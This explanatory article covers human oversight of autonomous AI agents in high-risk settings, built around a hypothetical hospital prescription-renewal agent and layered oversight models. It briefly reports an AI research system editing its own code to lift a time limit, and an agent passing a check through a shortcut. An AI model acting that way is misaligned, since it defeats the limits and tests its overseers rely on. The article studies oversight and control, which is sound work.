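# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents in high-risk settings: layers, teams and other safeguards

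## What is human oversight of an AI agent?

Human oversight of an AI agent is the work people do to keep the agent within safe limits while it acts on its own. They watch what it does, judge whether something is going wrong, and correct or stop it if so. For decades, researchers have studied how people supervise automatic machinery in aviation, nuclear power and industrial plants. AI agents are harder to supervise because they plan and carry out long series of actions through other software, often faster and in greater numbers than one person can follow.

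### From advice to action

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five functions that distinguish an agent from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and orders them. It uses outside tools, such as databases, web browsers and email. It carries out intermediate steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. It changes something outside itself, for example by moving money or overwriting a record. It also checks the results and adjusts its plan, which may mean trying again or handing over to a person. On this account, autonomy is a matter of degree. Some agents ask for confirmation before every action, while others run from start to finish alone. People still use the terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" loosely. An OECD working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares existing definitions and finds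 both differences and shared traits.

A system that only advises leaves the action to a person. Software that marks a possible tumour on an X-ray, for example, does nothing to the patient until a doctor acts. With an agent, people hand over both the action and much of the judgement about how to perform it. Passi and Singh (2026) call this delegating discretion in *The Oversight Fallacy*. An agent can misread the goal, plan poorly for a goal it has read correctly, or carry out a good plan badly, and the result may not show which happened.

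Advice and action are harder to separate in practice than on paper. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It concludes that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It advises deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own work) to oversee such a tool as if it were acting alone.

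In an invented example, a hospital group uses an agent to renew 2,000 repeat prescriptions a day. The agent opens each patient's record, looks up recent test results and other medicines, decides whether the old prescription is still suitable, writes the renewal into the record and sends it to a pharmacy. Each day, 20 of the renewals contain a harmful error. One might give too high a dose to a patient whose kidneys have weakened, and another might be for a drug that interacts dangerously with something a specialist started last week.

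### What makes a setting high-risk

A high-risk setting is one where errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. EU law defines its own "high-risk" category and attaches duties to it. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts an application that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and accepts lighter supervision for the first.

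Nannini and colleagues point out that most agents share a similar design, so they distinguish agents by the domain, the kind of outside action the agent takes and the people whose rights it affects. An agent that drafts sales emails and one that ranks job applicants can use the same model and the same mail server, but only the second can deprive someone of a livelihood.

High accuracy does not remove the need for oversight either. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), argues that a system that is right 99% of the time still needs watching, because the remaining 1% can include a very large number of errors, or a few with unacceptable consequences. The prescription agent is right 99% of the time, which would be excellent for a book recommender but here puts 20 patients in danger every day. Some of the damage may also be permanent, because correcting the record does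 not undo a dose the patient has already taken. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for supervising agents during the run partly because their wrong actions can be costly or irreversible.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for the human's position come from the idea of a control loop. In the European Commission's definitions, a human *in the loop* intervenes in every decision cycle of the system, which the same document considers impossible or undesirable in many cases. A human *on the loop* can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human *in command* oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether and when to use it.

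datos.gob.es gives everyday examples. An AI system reads applications for social benefits, checks them against other records and drafts a decision, but an employee decides and signs: that employee is in the loop. A bank's system blocks suspicious payments by itself, and an analyst who can review and reverse the block is on the loop. Where a public administration uses AI to rank inspections, the managers in command define its purpose, approve its operating rules, audit the results and can suspend it.

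The hypothetical hospital group could adopt any of these positions. A pharmacist could sign every renewal before it is sent. Or the renewals could go out by default while the pharmacist monitors them on a screen and cancels the bad ones. A medical director might decide that the agent may renew blood pressure tablets but never opioids.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test than the spatial picture by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the output appears anyway, the person is at most a "switch", able to redirect a process that runs without them. An agent that waits for approval therefore differs in kind from one that acts unless someone vetoes it within a short time, although a well-known scale of automation levels places the two next to each other.

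One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The same car brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene, so the driver can influence braking only by adjusting the settings beforehand. In *The End of the Loop*, a legal article on military AI, DiNapoli (2026) objects that the image of a loop helps with simple, linear systems but no longer suits complex ones. This objection has more force against a label for a whole agent than against a label for a particular action, since a person may approve one of an agent's actions, watch the next and never see the third.

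On Baum and Laux's definition, an overseer must have systematic preparation and be in a position to monitor and intervene so as to reduce the risk substantially. A pharmacist who clicks "approve" 2,000 times without reading does not meet this definition, despite being fully in the loop because nothing leaves without the click.

### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. The definition was developed from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. Reducing risk to a "sufficient" degree still leaves some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards.

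Oversight is *deliberate* when an organisation assigns people to the role, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. A nurse who happens to notice an odd dose does something valuable, but the hospital cannot count on it. Oversight is also often *distributed*, with an operator checking single outputs, a domain expert reviewing borderline cases and developers studying how the system behaves over time.

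To *monitor* is to observe the system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. To *intervene* is to act on what monitoring reveals. Interventions range from correcting one output to redesigning the system, and they include escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more authority, time or expertise. An overseer needs enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to take it, but may have one without the other. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

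The last part, *effective*, is the most demanding. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so an appointed reviewer, a dashboard and a signed procedure are not enough to show that oversight is effective. The EDPS also ties effectiveness to outcomes, but its working definition is narrower and requires at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It concentrates on live operation, when an operator can still act before an output takes effect. The broader definition suits agents better because it also covers people who never see an individual decision but can retrain or restrict the system. However, it does not settle what counts as "safe enough", and Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed measure.

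Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from easiest to hardest. The first is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the prescription agent cannot open a patient's record, it passes the case to a pharmacist, who needs to know what the agent has already done. Handover works only if a person or the system detects the limit, and the EDPS warns against assuming that the system will. A system may register high uncertainty and still carry on because its designers gave it no way to defer to a person.

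Handover will miss most of the 20 harmful renewals if they look like ordinary ones and the agent issues them without pausing. Catching them requires *error detection*, in which the overseer finds the faulty output and decides whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is visible, whether the particular overseer can recognise it and whether a workable correction exists.

*Synergy* is more demanding still, because the overseer must intervene on the 20 bad renewals and leave the 1,980 good ones alone. Ideally, person and machine together do better than either would separately. A nervous pharmacist who blocks several hundred sound renewals may catch every error and still leave patients without medicine they need. Oversight at this level therefore has to limit the harm caused by overseers as well as by the AI.

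### Why one overseer is not enough

Suppose the hospital group gives the whole job of oversight to one pharmacist at a screen. The agent can finish several prescription renewals while the pharmacist is still reading the first. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents in general produce intermediate actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

Each renewal also produces a log. Passi and Singh report a case in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A renewal might need far fewer steps, but there are 2,000 renewals a day.

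Reading only the final prescriptions would save time, but it wouldn't show how the agent reached them. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used the speed of one fly instead, and the answer passed the check because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The team found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked. A prescription can also be right by luck, and the same shortcut may produce a wrong one for the next patient. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor remedy because the reasoning that a model writes out can be incomplete or wrong.

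One person's knowledge is also limited. A pharmacist can recognise a dangerous dose but may not know how the agent reads laboratory results, or what changed when the supplier updated the model. Some faults are invisible in any single case. If one laboratory starts to report kidney function in a different unit, each affected renewal may look plausible, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares results across hospitals. The pharmacist does not have the data for that comparison and probably lacks the authority to switch the agent off, but still gets the blame. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who can absorb responsibility for a failure more easily than they can prevent it.

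More effort from the pharmacist would not reliably solve this problem. A long run of correct renewals encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to notice.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the underlying problem in industrial plants and flight decks, long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, typically watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so a once experienced operator who has spent years watching may be inexperienced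 when an emergency comes, and emergencies call for more skill than usual. Watching is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for much more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over that task, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training people.

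Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies unchanged to AI agents. She reasoned that people cannot check a computer in real time when it follows fully specified rules, because it decides faster and uses more information than any person can. An agent built on a language model does not follow fully specified rules, and a pharmacist may well see something the agent has missed. That is a reason to keep the pharmacist, but the speed and number of renewals would still make checking difficult, and the pharmacist's skill will still fade if the agent does all the routine work. Mitchell and colleagues think the irony does apply to AI agents, though they describe the evidence as still emerging.

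Bainbridge argued that the most one can expect of a human monitor is to judge at a higher level whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. She thought even this was impossible when the computer has the job because human judgement is not good enough, since the person then has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting its decisions. This is less of a problem for the prescription agent, because pharmacists know how to judge a renewal. Here, judging at a higher level would mean reviewing many renewals together, with enough time to find patterns and enough authority to restrict or retrain the system. That is a different job from watching a screen, and probably one for different people. Gaube and colleagues accordingly separate live supervision from slower review of the system and from the enforcement of rules, and they warn that live supervision may not be feasible where many agents interact.

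## How is oversight divided into layers?

Gaube and colleagues start with two layers. The task layer consists of the job, the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the rules and routines around them. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own task, which is to reduce risk. It also has its own staff and routines, and often software such as warning systems or audit logs. For the prescription agent, the task layer includes the agent, the patient records, the doctors who wrote the original prescriptions and the pharmacies that receive the renewals. The oversight layer includes the pharmacist, the screen the pharmacist looks at, and the time the hospital group allows for looking at it.

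### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

The oversight layer often needs at least three layers of its own. In *real-time oversight*, people watch individual outputs and halt, change or override them before they do harm. In *systemic oversight*, people review many cases, often over days or weeks, then retrain or redesign the system or change the work around it. In *compliance oversight*, people enforce legal and contractual duties. One of the paper's most detailed examples is software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding and other acute problems.

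| Layer | Who acts | What they look at | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The software's flags, confidence scores and highlighted areas, compared with the scan and the patient's history | Continuously, scan by scan | Ignore or override the output, seek a second opinion, alert the stroke or neurosurgery team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, IT tickets | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update | Retrain the model, redesign alerts, change protocols or training, restrict or suspend use |
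| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of adverse events, negligence claims, findings from the other two layers | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Order retraining or recertification, restrict or withdraw approval, impose sanctions |

The division mixes two principles. Real-time and systemic oversight differ in time span and number of cases. Compliance oversight differs in its standard, because a compliance officer judges the system against formal requirements rather than local clinicians' preferences. Its timing is less clear, because the definition has compliance officers monitoring the task in real time, while the worked examples rely largely on scheduled audits and incident reports. Nannini and colleagues divide oversight by time alone, into review after the fact, real-time intervention and continuous monitoring of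 the system, so enforcing rules has no separate layer. A hospital that organised its oversight that way could find every technical fault and still have nobody responsible for checking whether the agent is approved for use with children.

The layers describe roles, so one person can work in several. A radiologist who uses the software to read a scan is part of the task layer. They become a real-time overseer when they override a wrong result, and can then report a recurring fault to the systemic team.

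### The control loop

Overseers in every layer go through the same cycle. Gaube and colleagues model it on a feedback loop, such as a thermostat that compares a room's temperature with its setting and turns the heating on or off. Overseers *monitor* the task, *assess the risk* against the goals of oversight, *decide* what to do, and then *intervene* or do nothing. Any intervention changes the task, so they have to monitor it again.

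Monitoring here means detecting a signal among noise. The overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. The cues have to be available in time, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A researcher in the fruit fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed relied on one well-chosen cue. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "on the ground" or "swinging". A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of the two should show one rising as the other falls, and the researcher could see at a glance whether the analysis still resembled a walking fly. However, the plot would still look right if every label were shifted by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that numbers items from zero and another that starts at one.

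When assessing risk, a radiologist considers how likely and how serious harm to one patient would be, and how far to trust their own judgement under the current workload. A systemic team considers how widespread and persistent a fault is. The decision may follow a fixed rule or rest on professional judgement.

To intervene, overseers need authority, skill, willingness and an accurate understanding of the situation. If several people share the job, they also have to coordinate. The intervention must also be feasible. For example, a pharmacist may have a button that stops all prescription renewals across the hospital group, but few would press it over one doubtful dose because it would leave so many patients waiting.

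When overseers find a risk they cannot reduce themselves, they can ask another layer to act on it, or give that layer information that helps with its own assessment.

### From one bad prescription to many

For example, an agent might renew a prescription at the old dose even though the patient's kidneys have weakened since the last one. The pharmacist sees the dose beside the latest kidney result (monitor) and knows that the drug builds up when the kidneys clear it slowly, so an overdose is likely and could be serious (assess). The pharmacist decides to stop the renewal, then cancels it and asks the doctor for a lower dose. If the order has already gone out, the pharmacist also has to phone the pharmacy.

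This protects one patient, but the agent may repeat the mistake tomorrow. The pharmacist therefore flags the case to the hospital group's systemic team.

Suppose one laboratory's switch to a different unit for kidney function causes 8 of the day's 20 harmful renewals. If that laboratory's patients account for 100 of the 2,000 renewals, 8% of their renewals are harmful, compared with about 0.6% for everyone else. A dashboard that shows only the overall rate of 1% hides the difference. Gaube and colleagues list this kind of masking as one way tools for systemic oversight fail.

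The timing of the review also affects how many patients are harmed. If the systemic team meets once a week, the laboratory's change can produce 56 harmful renewals before anyone looks for a pattern. The hospital group could require an immediate review after three similar flags. If the pharmacist catches half of the first day's eight errors, the review starts that day. If the pharmacist catches none, there are no flags to trigger a review, and the team has to find the pattern another way, perhaps from reports by patients who feel ill or a sudden jump in the laboratory's values.

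Once the team has found the cause, it works through the same four steps on a larger scale. It establishes how many patients the fault affects, stops the agent from handling that laboratory's patients and asks the supplier to correct the unit conversion. It also searches past renewals for patients already taking the wrong dose. A compliance officer checks which legal and contractual duties the incident triggers, asks for evidence that the correction works and can keep the restriction in place until it arrives. Information also has to go back down to the pharmacists, because they now have 100 extra renewals a day to handle by hand.

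### Trying out the template

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template with headings under which an organisation writes down who oversees what, and with which tools and powers. Small groups of co-authors filled it in for four uses of AI.

In the hiring example, a system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, particularly for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician compares groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether the problems that reach them amount to unfairness. Writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which two people with formal oversight duties may each leave a problem to the other. The completed template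 suggests how this could happen. The technician and the compliance officers can each stop the scoring, every layer reports to the other two, and all of them act at their own discretion, so there is no fixed point at which a particular person must step in.

Air traffic controllers cannot pause an aircraft in flight while they think, so they oversee the software in real time as part of their ordinary work. Each time they accept or reject a route it suggests, they are also checking it. Their supervisors watch several sectors of airspace at once and can merge sectors when the workload is too light or split them when it is too heavy. Changes to the systems often go through several weeks of simulation without an incident before anyone uses them. Many organisations also keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely.

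With automated insulin delivery, the real-time overseer is usually the patient, or a parent or school nurse if the patient is a child. They compare the pump's suggestions with how the patient feels, and can check blood sugar with a finger prick or turn the automation off. But the pump often adjusts insulin while the patient is asleep, when oversight depends on an alarm that wakes someone. One risk listed in the template is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because there are too many alarms. Clinicians review the data every three months. The group that completed this example did not fill in a compliance layer, although medical device authorities regulate such pumps heavily.

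Air traffic control and the fourth example, the head-scan software, have the most complete sets of layers. The head-scan example also includes risks within oversight itself, such as a systemic team that gradually accepts a fault as normal.

These trials tested whether the template was feasible and useful, but not whether oversight designed with it reduces harm. Nobody compared missed diagnoses or unfair rejections with and without the template, and the people who filled it in had helped to write the framework. The hiring case is reasonable evidence that the exercise can expose a gap on paper. Detailed answers also required several kinds of expertise, including that of people who do the task every day and specialists in the technology and in AI governance. A small clinic may not have them all.

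### Pressure and time: two other models

The layered view of safety is older than AI agents. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traced the control of industrial hazards through six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff and the work itself. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass down the levels, while work logs, incident reports and accident analyses pass up.

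The levels react at different speeds. Rasmussen noted that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, and by then the technology had changed. Lawmakers responded with general duties that left the details to companies. That put the decisions closer to the work, but Rasmussen wrote that a control system can perform no better than the information it receives, so regulators needed good information about what companies were doing.

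Rasmussen also explained how a well-designed system becomes unsafe without anyone intending it. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, so everyday practice drifts towards the boundary of what is safe. Extra safeguards can conceal the drift, because when one of several defences lapses, nothing visibly goes wrong and people may not notice. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, people in different places had made separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetable. Each was trying to keep costs down in their own area, and none could see how the decisions combined.

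The same could happen in the hospital group. The finance director might cut the pharmacist's hours because the agent has a good record. The systemic team would then receive fewer flags and move from weekly to monthly reviews. The supplier might also drop an automatic check, assuming that pharmacists look at everything. Each decision is sensible on its own, and a completed template would still list an overseer in every layer. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people working near them and let those people practise coping at the boundaries. The hospital group might do this by agreeing on a minimum number of pharmacist hours and showing it to everyone whose decisions affect those hours.

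The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework of 2021, a response to the problem of accountability for autonomous weapons, places more emphasis on time. It is a grid of nine blocks. The rows are the technology, the people working with it (the *socio-technical* layer) and governance, and the columns are before, during and after use. Before a military mission, for instance, the governance block contains the mandate from the United Nations or NATO, the socio-technical block the rules of engagement, and the technical block the weapon's control settings.

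The Dutch armed forces have an instrument of control in all nine blocks for conventional weapons. A fully autonomous weapon leaves two gaps, both in the "during" column. Operators have no ongoing control over the specific actions the weapon takes to reach its goal, and no independent institution monitors it while it operates. The link between the columns is also weak. Lessons from the review after one mission often don't make it into the mandate for the next, possibly because the national government conducts the review while the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

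A hospital could use the grid to find similar gaps. It may have a careful approval process before the agent starts work and a thorough investigation after an accident, but no one outside the hospital watching in between. The template's compliance row might look complete because it contains an officer's name, even if that officer is only involved at the annual audit. The grid fits a military mission, which has a beginning and an end, better than a prescription service, where the agent works every day and each software update starts a new "before" stage.

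The three models are useful for different jobs. Gaube and colleagues' template is the most practical for deciding what a particular overseer should look at and be able to do, but it does not include an explanation of how commercial pressure weakens oversight. Rasmussen explains this, but draws on studies of hazards such as chemical plants and ferries, and offers little guidance on which cues a pharmacist needs on a screen. The grid is good for finding a phase of use that nobody covers, but much less useful for judging whether the people in an occupied block are doing the job well.

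### Limits set in advance

Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight of many interacting agents is feasible, partly because the agents' combined behaviour can be hard to interpret. They suggest that such systems may also need guardrails that people put in place before deployment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks, which undo a system's changes, might not work well on AI agents either.

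Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop the idea of guardrails into a form of oversight. Three of the four also co-wrote the framework of Gaube and colleagues, so the paper extends that framework but isn't independent support for it. Baum and colleagues borrow from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the work of supervising a machine into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Because closely monitoring an agent defeats the purpose of delegating work to it, they move most of the supervisor's effort to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards.

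Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it writes a *normative agenda*, a documented set of conditions for its work. It has four kinds of content, which the hospital group might fill in like this:

- **Purposes:** renew repeat prescriptions for patients whose condition is stable.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** never renew opioids, and never change a dose.
- **Considerations:** leaving a patient without an essential medicine is also a harm, so the agent should not treat refusal as the safe choice in every case.
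- **Escalation triggers:** hand the case to a pharmacist if the kidney test is more than six months old or a specialist has recently prescribed something new.

After the agent has worked for a while, people inspect what it did and revise the agenda, then repeat the cycle. Inspection has to cover long stretches of work because some harms emerge only across many actions. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that was already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them, and the research leader, who cares about supervising students, would have objected to the pattern. Someone approving the refusals one by one might have agreed to them all, while someone reviewing the whole week would see the problem only after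 the students had missed their meetings. If the agenda had included giving students priority from the start, the agent could have taken that into account in every decision.

An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it, whether training, built-in restrictions or outside controls. Passi and Singh give an example of a limit that was too easy to change. The company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist to automate research and gave its experiments a time limit. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

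A harder problem is that people cannot write limits for dangers they have not thought of. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions. They add that testing long series of actions thoroughly costs more than most deployers can afford, which is another of their reasons for supervising agents while they run. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda will be incomplete, so they want people to keep revising it, and they suggest trying out drafts in simulation first. This works well where early mistakes do little harm, but in the hospital, staff may not discover a gap that simulation missed until a patient has taken the wrong dose.

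Baum and colleagues retain real-time oversight but use escalation triggers to determine when a person comes back in, which keeps the amount of live checking manageable. Nannini and colleagues also hold that irreversible actions still need real-time measures, such as confirmation before the action goes ahead. In the hospital group, the triggers might send the pharmacist 100 of the 2,000 daily renewals, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones. The pharmacist could then give each of the 100 proper attention. The other eight harmful renewals would still go out without anyone looking at them, and would be discovered only in a later review or when a patient fell ill.

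## How do separate teams and organisations share control?

No single organisation controls the whole supply chain behind an AI agent. The hospital group can write escalation triggers, but another company built the agent that has to follow them, and that company probably did not train the language model inside it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use an AI system and what is at stake if it fails, but may not know about weaknesses found further up the supply chain.

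### Who controls what

Five parties might be involved with the prescription agent. The *model developer* trains the general-purpose language model. The *agent builder* adds instructions and tools and sells the result, which usually makes it the provider. The hospital group is the deployer, and the pharmacist is the front-line overseer. An *outside assessor*, such as an auditor or regulator, examines the arrangement independently.

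| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and test results, and what changed between versions | The model, and how long older versions stay available | Judge whether a renewal suits a patient, or cancel it |
| Agent builder | The agent's instructions and tools, and logs from several hospitals if its contracts allow | Instructions, tools, built-in limits, and which version of the model the agent uses | Retrain the model, or decide how much risk a hospital should accept |
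| Hospital group | Patient records, incident reports, daily numbers of renewals and escalations | The agent's permissions and workload, staffing, and whether to use the agent at all | Find out why the model behaves differently, or correct it |
| Pharmacist | The cases on the screen and those patients' records | Individual renewals | See cases the agent never escalated, or repair a recurring fault |
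| Outside assessor | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | Usually nothing directly, though a regulator can order changes | Act fast enough to stop a particular renewal |

Buying the agent does not give the hospital group control over the rest of the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and proposes a register of who holds each one. On this view, recording a company as the owner of the finished system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. The division can also shift, because under the EU's AI Act a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider. A hospital whose IT department reworks such an agent could therefore take on a builder's duties without the staff to carry them out.

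### An update on a Friday evening

Suppose the pharmacist catches all 12 harmful renewals among the 100 that the agent escalates each day. The agent escalates some of the 100 because the patient's last kidney test is more than six months old.

On Friday evening the agent builder moves its customers to a new version of the model because the developer is about to retire the old one. The new version dates a kidney test from the day a clinic filed the result instead of the day it took the blood sample. Several clinics recently switched record software, which gave their old results a new filing date. The agent now treats those results as recent and stops escalating the patients concerned. The pharmacist's queue shrinks from 100 cases a day to 60, and the missing 40 include 5 of the 12 harmful ones.

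The weekend pharmacist handles every case correctly and finishes early. On Monday morning the regular pharmacist wonders where the other cases are and calls the medical director. By then 80 renewals have skipped the check, and 10 harmful prescriptions have gone out that a pharmacist would previously have caught.

No party can fix this alone. The medical director orders the agent to send pharmacists every renewal for a drug that the kidneys clear, which limits the harm but doesn't explain it. The agent builder compares logs from before and after the update, finds the date error and returns the hospital group to the old version, which it can do only because the developer agrees to keep that version running for another month. Hospital staff trace the 80 patients and phone them. An auditor later finds that nobody at the hospital knew about the update because the builder's notice went to an IT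 inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

The investigation depends on records held by other companies. Passi and Singh advise deployers to adopt an agent only if the supplier agrees to access to incident logs, rights to independent assessment and rules on keeping data, so that they don't have to rely on its goodwill later. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records can support a judgement about liability only if they show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened. A list of the weekend's renewals would not be enough, because the hospital group also needs to know which version of the model handled each renewal and who approved the switch.

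### Why testing can miss a fault

The agent builder had tested the new version, and it passed. Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory suggests how an agent can pass a test despite making a mistake. The biologists and computer scientists there turn ordinary laboratory work into repeatable tasks to compare agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They run an agent under conditions set in advance, then review its outputs, logs and failures. This is how they discovered that an agent had used one fly's speed for a whole group, even though its final figures were within the accepted range.

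The team debated how much to tell the agent. A short prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A long one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that a pass would partly reflect the prompt writer's skill. Other scientists would word their requests differently, so a test built around one careful prompt might say little about the results they would get. Ryo, the lead researcher, ran a small experiment in which the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. A single pass also didn't show whether the agent would succeed again with the same wording.

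An agent builder that tests on tidy records is in a similar position. It may never have seen a kidney result with two different dates, while the hospital group has thousands of them but did not know a new version was coming. The builder could give two weeks' notice of each new version, and the hospital could test it on awkward past cases before it reached patients. The fieldwork covers only one laboratory that evaluates agents, so it cannot show how often tests mislead hospitals, but the problem is not specific to biology.

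### Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it

Passi and Singh want deployers to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials for other systems, require it to redo work, inspect its records, escalate a concern or contest an output before anyone relies on it. Before the agent starts work, a hospital also has to settle several related questions that *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* treats as open research problems, including who watches for changes in behaviour after deployment, who may suspend approval and how duties change after an update.

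The hospital group might let the pharmacist on duty approve or reject escalated renewals and pause the agent for a particular drug or clinic. Any pharmacist on duty could also stop it completely. Only the medical director could restart it, once the builder has explained the fault and the hospital has rerun its test cases. Restarting would require more authority than stopping because an unnecessary pause usually causes a delay of a few hours, while a premature restart exposes another day's patients to the same fault. The director would also approve new versions and any change to the agent's permissions. The IT department would make those changes, and the builder could not widen the agent's access on its own.

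At night, someone with the power to stop the agent must be reachable and able to log in from home. It is cheaper to let the agent prepare renewals overnight and send them only after a pharmacist arrives in the morning, since few patients need a repeat prescription in the middle of the night. An agent that helps to run a power grid cannot delay its actions until morning, so its deployer has to pay for night staff.

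At a shift handover, the outgoing pharmacist has to tell the incoming one what is different from usual. On that Friday, one line in the handover note would have helped: "New model version since 6 p.m.; expect about 100 cases a day." The note should also list any restrictions in force and why, the unresolved cases, when each of those patients will run out of medicine, and whether the agent has already sent anything to a pharmacy. It should name the person who can authorise a restart that night. The outgoing pharmacist stays responsible until the incoming one confirms the handover.

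The hospital group must also decide what happens when nobody answers. Letting the renewal through is a poor default when the agent has marked the case as doubtful, but waiting can also harm patients, such as someone with epilepsy who has two tablets left. An unanswered case could go to a second pharmacist after one hour and to the on-call doctor after two hours, or sooner if the medicine is about to run out. If the doctor does not respond either, the agent could stop accepting similar cases and direct patients to an emergency supply.

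None of these rules would have helped over the weekend, because the agent raised no alert. The hospital group needs a separate alarm for days with unusually few escalations. If escalations arise independently and average 100 a day, most days will have between 80 and 120. A count of 60 would be very unlikely by chance, so an automatic check could have called the medical director on Saturday evening.

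### When agents pass work to other agents

The prescription agent might consist of several agents. One reads the patient's record, another checks for drug interactions and a third writes the order. The interaction checker might belong to a different company. Each company could then supervise its own agents properly while nobody follows a renewal from start to finish.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The last of the report's ten principles, on human oversight, calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Oversight can include approval before an action, live monitoring, review in batches and help from AI. Under this principle, agent builders should provide the screens and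 the means to pause, and deployers should choose the combination that suits their work. Where agents delegate to sub-agents or work across organisations, whoever operates the *orchestration layer*, the software that distributes tasks among the agents, should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain.

This duty falls on whichever party runs that software, either the agent builder, if it offers the software as an online service, or the hospital group. That party would need to ensure that a stop order reaches every sub-agent and that a ban on renewing opioids still applies after one agent hands the task to another. The rule does not give the responsible party access to information held by other companies, so the contract between the companies has to provide it. For example, a builder may see that another company's checker returned "no interaction" without being able to see which list of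 drugs it consulted. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory, and oversight of several interacting agents is one of the areas it regards as least settled.

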